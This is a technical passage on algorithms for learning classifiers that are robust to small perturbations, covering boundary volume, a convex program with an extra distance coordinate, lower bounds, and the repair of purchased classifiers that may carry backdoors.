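The algorithm must still choose a threshold. A random threshold gives low error, low noise sensitivity and few isolated points on average, but perhaps no single threshold gives all three at once. A mixture of four thresholds with suitable weights does, because by Carathéodory's theorem any average of points in three dimensions is a weighted average of at most four of them. To turn the mixture into one classifier, the algorithm cuts space into four slabs perpendicular to a random direction and uses one threshold in each. In high dimension, each slab then contains nearly the right share of the mistakes and of the robust points. Using only four slabs limits the added boundary volume, which is of order r per cut.

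The final classifier has error at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(r + ε), and the running time is n^Õ(1/ε²). An informal version of the theorem gives the boundary volume as O(r), but the proof has an additional ε term. The theorem also requires ε ≥ n^(−1/7), because the random direction works only in high dimension. For ε = 0.1, n must be at least ten million. The proof bounds the boundary volume by about 2,000r plus a multiple of ε, so the bound is informative only for r below 0.0005.

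Classifying a single point is also slow, taking time n^Õ(1/ε²). The corrector estimates φ from one fixed set of noise vectors, which must be large enough to work for every point.

The structure of the output also lets a user check robustness around a given point x, which is intractable for an arbitrary PTF. The user estimates φ(x) and accepts x if the estimate is at most 0.1. A customer who buys such a classifier can therefore verify its robustness at most points without trusting the seller, but must still trust the seller about its accuracy. The check can err with small probability because the noise vectors are random. If P = BPP, meaning that randomness never gives more than a polynomial speed-up, a deterministic check exists.

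### Two parallel hyperplanes

The corrector works because halfspaces have no isolated points. It can fail when the classifier's boundary is two parallel hyperplanes close together. On Gaussian data with r = 0.01, let f(x) = 1 in the band −0.02 < x₁ < 0.02 and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. The band contains 1.6% of the data. The points within 0.01 of either side of the band also make up 1.6%, and half of them are inside it. So f is a robust classifier, with only twice the boundary volume of a halfspace.

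The noise has standard deviation 0.1, much larger than the band's width. Even for a point at the centre of the band, 84% of the noisy copies fall outside it. Every point in the band is therefore isolated, and the corrector flips them all. The output is the constant 0, with error 1.6%, however small ε is. The constraints in the regression fail too, because any classifier very close to f must also have many isolated points. Lange and colleagues make this argument with hyperplanes at distance r/100.

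Less noise would preserve the band but weaken the corrector, because the noise distributions around x and x′ overlap substantially only if the noise is several times r. Smoothing alone cannot distinguish a genuine thin region from an island.

### An extra coordinate for distance

Lange and colleagues solved the problem for Gaussian data in November 2026, for every class of robust functions at once. Their benchmark is the set of all classifiers f with

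Bdry_r(f) ≤ Kr for every r > 0,

where K ≥ 1 is a number the user chooses. Let opt_K be the lowest ordinary error in this set. Halfspaces belong to it with K = 1, and so does the band above with K = 1.6. A PTF whose polynomial is a product of d linear factors belongs to it with K = 0.8d or less (or 1, if that is larger), because a perturbation that changes its label must cross one of d hyperplanes.

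A natural approach is to control how much p varies over each ball of radius r. The label can change within distance r of x only if the threshold t lies between the minimum and maximum of p on the ball around x. For a random t, the expected boundary volume is therefore at most the average difference between the two. This average is convex in the coefficients of p, but computing it is NP-hard. Limiting the slope of p everywhere is easy but too strict, since an accurate polynomial must rise steeply from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

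The solution is to fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a, which stands for distance. For a > 0, the value Q(x, a) should be an upper bound on the predictor within distance a of x, and for a < 0 it should be a lower bound within distance |a|. The slice Q(x, 0) is the predictor itself. In its ideal form, the learner solves the following convex program:

- minimise the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|;
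- keep the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) at most a constant times Kr;
- require ‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a at every point (x, a), where ∇ₓ is the gradient in x alone.

The gradient constraint ensures that the predictor Q(·, 0) stays between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) on the ball of radius r around x. Let x′ be any point in this ball, and consider the straight path from (x, r) to (x′, 0) along which a falls at unit speed. The point in x-space moves at speed at most 1, so its movement can raise Q at a rate of at most ‖∇ₓQ‖₂. The fall in a lowers Q at the rate ∂Q/∂a, which is at least as large by the constraint. Q therefore never increases along the path, so Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The path from (x, −r) similarly gives Q(x′, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). Any threshold outside the interval between these bounds gives the ball a single label.

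For example, let r = 0.05 and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The function Q(x, a) = Φ((x₁ + a)/0.1) is a smoothed version of the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0. Its derivatives in x₁ and a are equal, so it satisfies the gradient constraint.

| x₁ | Q(x, −r) | Q(x, r) | Thresholds that may allow a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.933 | 24% |
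| 0.2 | 0.933 | 0.994 | 6% |

The last column averages 4.0% over Gaussian data, equal to the halfspace's boundary volume at this radius. The predictor Q(x, 0) differs from the halfspace by 3.2% on average.

The training data contain labels but no distances, so they give no direct information about Q for nonzero a; the constraints supply it. Each f in the benchmark class defines a function of x and a. For nonnegative a, this function is 1 when some point within a of x has label 1 under f, and for negative a, it is 1 when all points within |a| of x do. It satisfies a version of the gradient rule, and the average gap between its values at a = r and a = −r is exactly the boundary volume of f. Smoothing this function and cutting off its high-degree terms gives a polynomial that nearly satisfies the program.

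### From average to local guarantees

Cutting off the high degrees introduces small violations of the gradient constraint, so the actual program only limits their average square. An average does not certify any particular ball. The learner therefore smooths Q with Gaussian noise of scale σ and uses the smoothed polynomial P. If the violation is small on average around x, a Harnack inequality, which compares Gaussian averages at nearby points, limits it at every point z near x. The bound grows by a factor of

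exp((‖z − x‖₂² + a²)/(2σ²)).

The average squared violation must be exponentially small in r²/σ² to offset this factor throughout the ball. If it is, widening each interval by r at both ends makes the intervals valid for all but a fraction Kr/4 of points.

These requirements set the degree. Smoothing changes a function in the class by about Kσ, so σ has to be about ε/K. Cutting off the terms above degree d leaves violations of order e^(−σ²d), and making these smaller than e^(−r²/σ²) takes a degree of at least r²/σ⁴. Together with the 1/σ² that ordinary regression needs, this gives a running time of

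n^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

If Kr is at most of order ε, the first term dominates and the running time is n^Õ(K²/ε²). For any radius r, the running time is at most n^Õ(K²/ε⁴), because the bound on boundary volume becomes trivial once r exceeds 1/K. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 100, and the second is 1 at r = 0.01, 100 at r = 0.1 and 10,000 at r = 1.

With probability at least 4/5, a single random threshold then gives a classifier whose error and boundary volume are both at most ten times their averages. This is enough if opt_K is zero. To achieve an error of opt_K + O(ε), the learner again mixes thresholds, but it needs only three because it controls only two quantities. A fair-division theorem, of the kind used in the necklace-splitting problem, shows that at most 24 parallel cuts can divide all the relevant sets in the right proportions. This works in any dimension, so the condition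 ε ≥ n^(−1/7) is no longer needed. The cuts add at most 19r to the boundary volume. According to Lange and colleagues, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed both the extra coordinate and this way of dividing the space.

The final classifier has error at most opt_K + O(ε) and boundary volume O(Kr). Setting ε = Kr makes both terms in the exponent equal to 1/r². In time n^Õ(1/r²), the learner therefore achieves given-label robust error at most

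opt_K + O(Kr).

### How close to optimal

Statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, need n^Ω(K²/ε²) time to learn the whole benchmark class to within ε of the best ordinary error, even if their output need not be robust. The hard functions are PTFs of the form sgn(p(v·x)), where v is a hidden direction and p has degree of order K. When Kr is at most of order ε, robustness therefore adds at most logarithmic factors to the exponent. For larger r, there is still a gap between the lower bound on the exponent, which scales as 1/ε², and the upper bound, which scales as 1/ε⁴.

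The table lists the exponent of n for several classes when Kr is at most of order ε. It omits constants, and for the learner it also omits logarithmic factors.

| Class | K | Learner | Statistical query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | 1 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε² | m²/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √log m | (log m)/ε² | log m/log log m + 1/ε² |
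| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | √log n | (log n)/ε² | log(1/ε) |
| Convex sets | n^(1/4) | √n/ε² | √n/log n + 1/ε² |

The lower bounds hold only if ε is not too small compared with 1/n. They match the learner's upper bounds for the first two classes but leave a wide gap for boxes.

For halfspaces, neither algorithm is always better. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the 2025 algorithm has the smaller exponent, about 10,000 compared with about 1,010,000 for the 2026 algorithm with K = 1. When ε is much larger than r, the 2026 algorithm has the better guarantee on boundary volume, of order r rather than ε. On Gaussian data, a third option is to use the recent proper learners for Boolean functions of halfspaces. They output functions in that class, which have small boundary volume at every radius. But their error guarantee is relative to the best function in the class, whose error can be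 higher than opt_K.

The 2026 theorem would extend from Gaussian data to isotropic, strongly log-concave distributions, with the same exponent up to logarithmic factors, assuming an approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. A distribution is strongly log-concave if the logarithm of its density curves downward at least as much as that of some fixed Gaussian.

Some assumption about the data is necessary. If the data are uniform over exponentially many points that are far apart, such as the codewords of an error-correcting code, then any labelling of these points is robust. A learner therefore cannot predict the label of a point it has not seen, and needs exponentially many examples.

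### Repairing a given classifier

A bank that buys a loan-approval model has a different problem because the classifier is already trained. The seller may have planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets someone change the decision by slightly altering an application. Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that backdoors can be cryptographically undetectable.

When the data are Gaussian, one remedy is for the bank to draw fresh Gaussian points, label them with the purchased model and use the 2026 learner to train a replacement. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kr) whether or not the original was robust, and it makes similar predictions if the original was close to a robust function.

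*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption about the distribution. Its algorithm receives samples from the data and a classifier f that supposedly has small boundary volume, and it may query f at any point. It must either reject f or output a classifier that is close to f and has small boundary volume. It may reject only if f does not have small boundary volume. Even then it may output a suitable classifier instead, so it does not have to decide whether f has small boundary volume.

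With this generality, a promise at radius r gives a repaired classifier that is robust only at a radius of about r/√n, which is 100 times smaller in 10,000 dimensions. Lange and colleagues report that Zampetakis and colleagues prove this loss unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when nothing is known about the distribution. How much the repaired classifier may differ from f also depends on the boundary volume, and greater accuracy requires f to have a more regular boundary. These results come from a workshop talk, and the paper was still in preparation in November 2026.

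### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

All these guarantees are for Euclidean balls. The corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius δ are at Euclidean distance δ√n from its center, so robustness at ℓ2 radius r guarantees robustness only at ℓ∞ radius r/√n. For n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.0001. To guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 in the same dimension, the learner would need r = 1, where the bound O(Kr) on boundary volume is trivial.

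As with the distribution-free learners, the conversion is tight for a halfspace with equal weights but very loose for a sparse one. For sgn(x₁), 0.8% of Gaussian points are within ℓ2 distance 0.01 of the boundary, but only 0.008% are within ℓ∞ distance 0.0001, so the converted bound is 100 times too large.

Part of the 2026 method would work directly for ℓ∞. If the gradient constraint uses the dual norm ‖∇ₓQ‖₁ in place of ‖∇ₓQ‖₂, the same argument along straight paths bounds the predictor on a box. The smoothing step is the obstacle, because its exponential factor depends on the Euclidean distance to the corner, which is δ√n. Following the proof with this change suggests a running time of

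n^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴nδ²/ε⁴)

for boundary volume O(Kδ), where K now measures ℓ∞ boundary volume. This is an inference from the ℓ2 proof, and Lange and colleagues do not state it. In 10,000 dimensions, K would be about 1 for sgn(x₁) and about 80 for the halfspace with equal weights, so a sparse target would be much easier to learn. The extra factor of n in the exponent would be harmless only while Kδ√n is at most of order ε.
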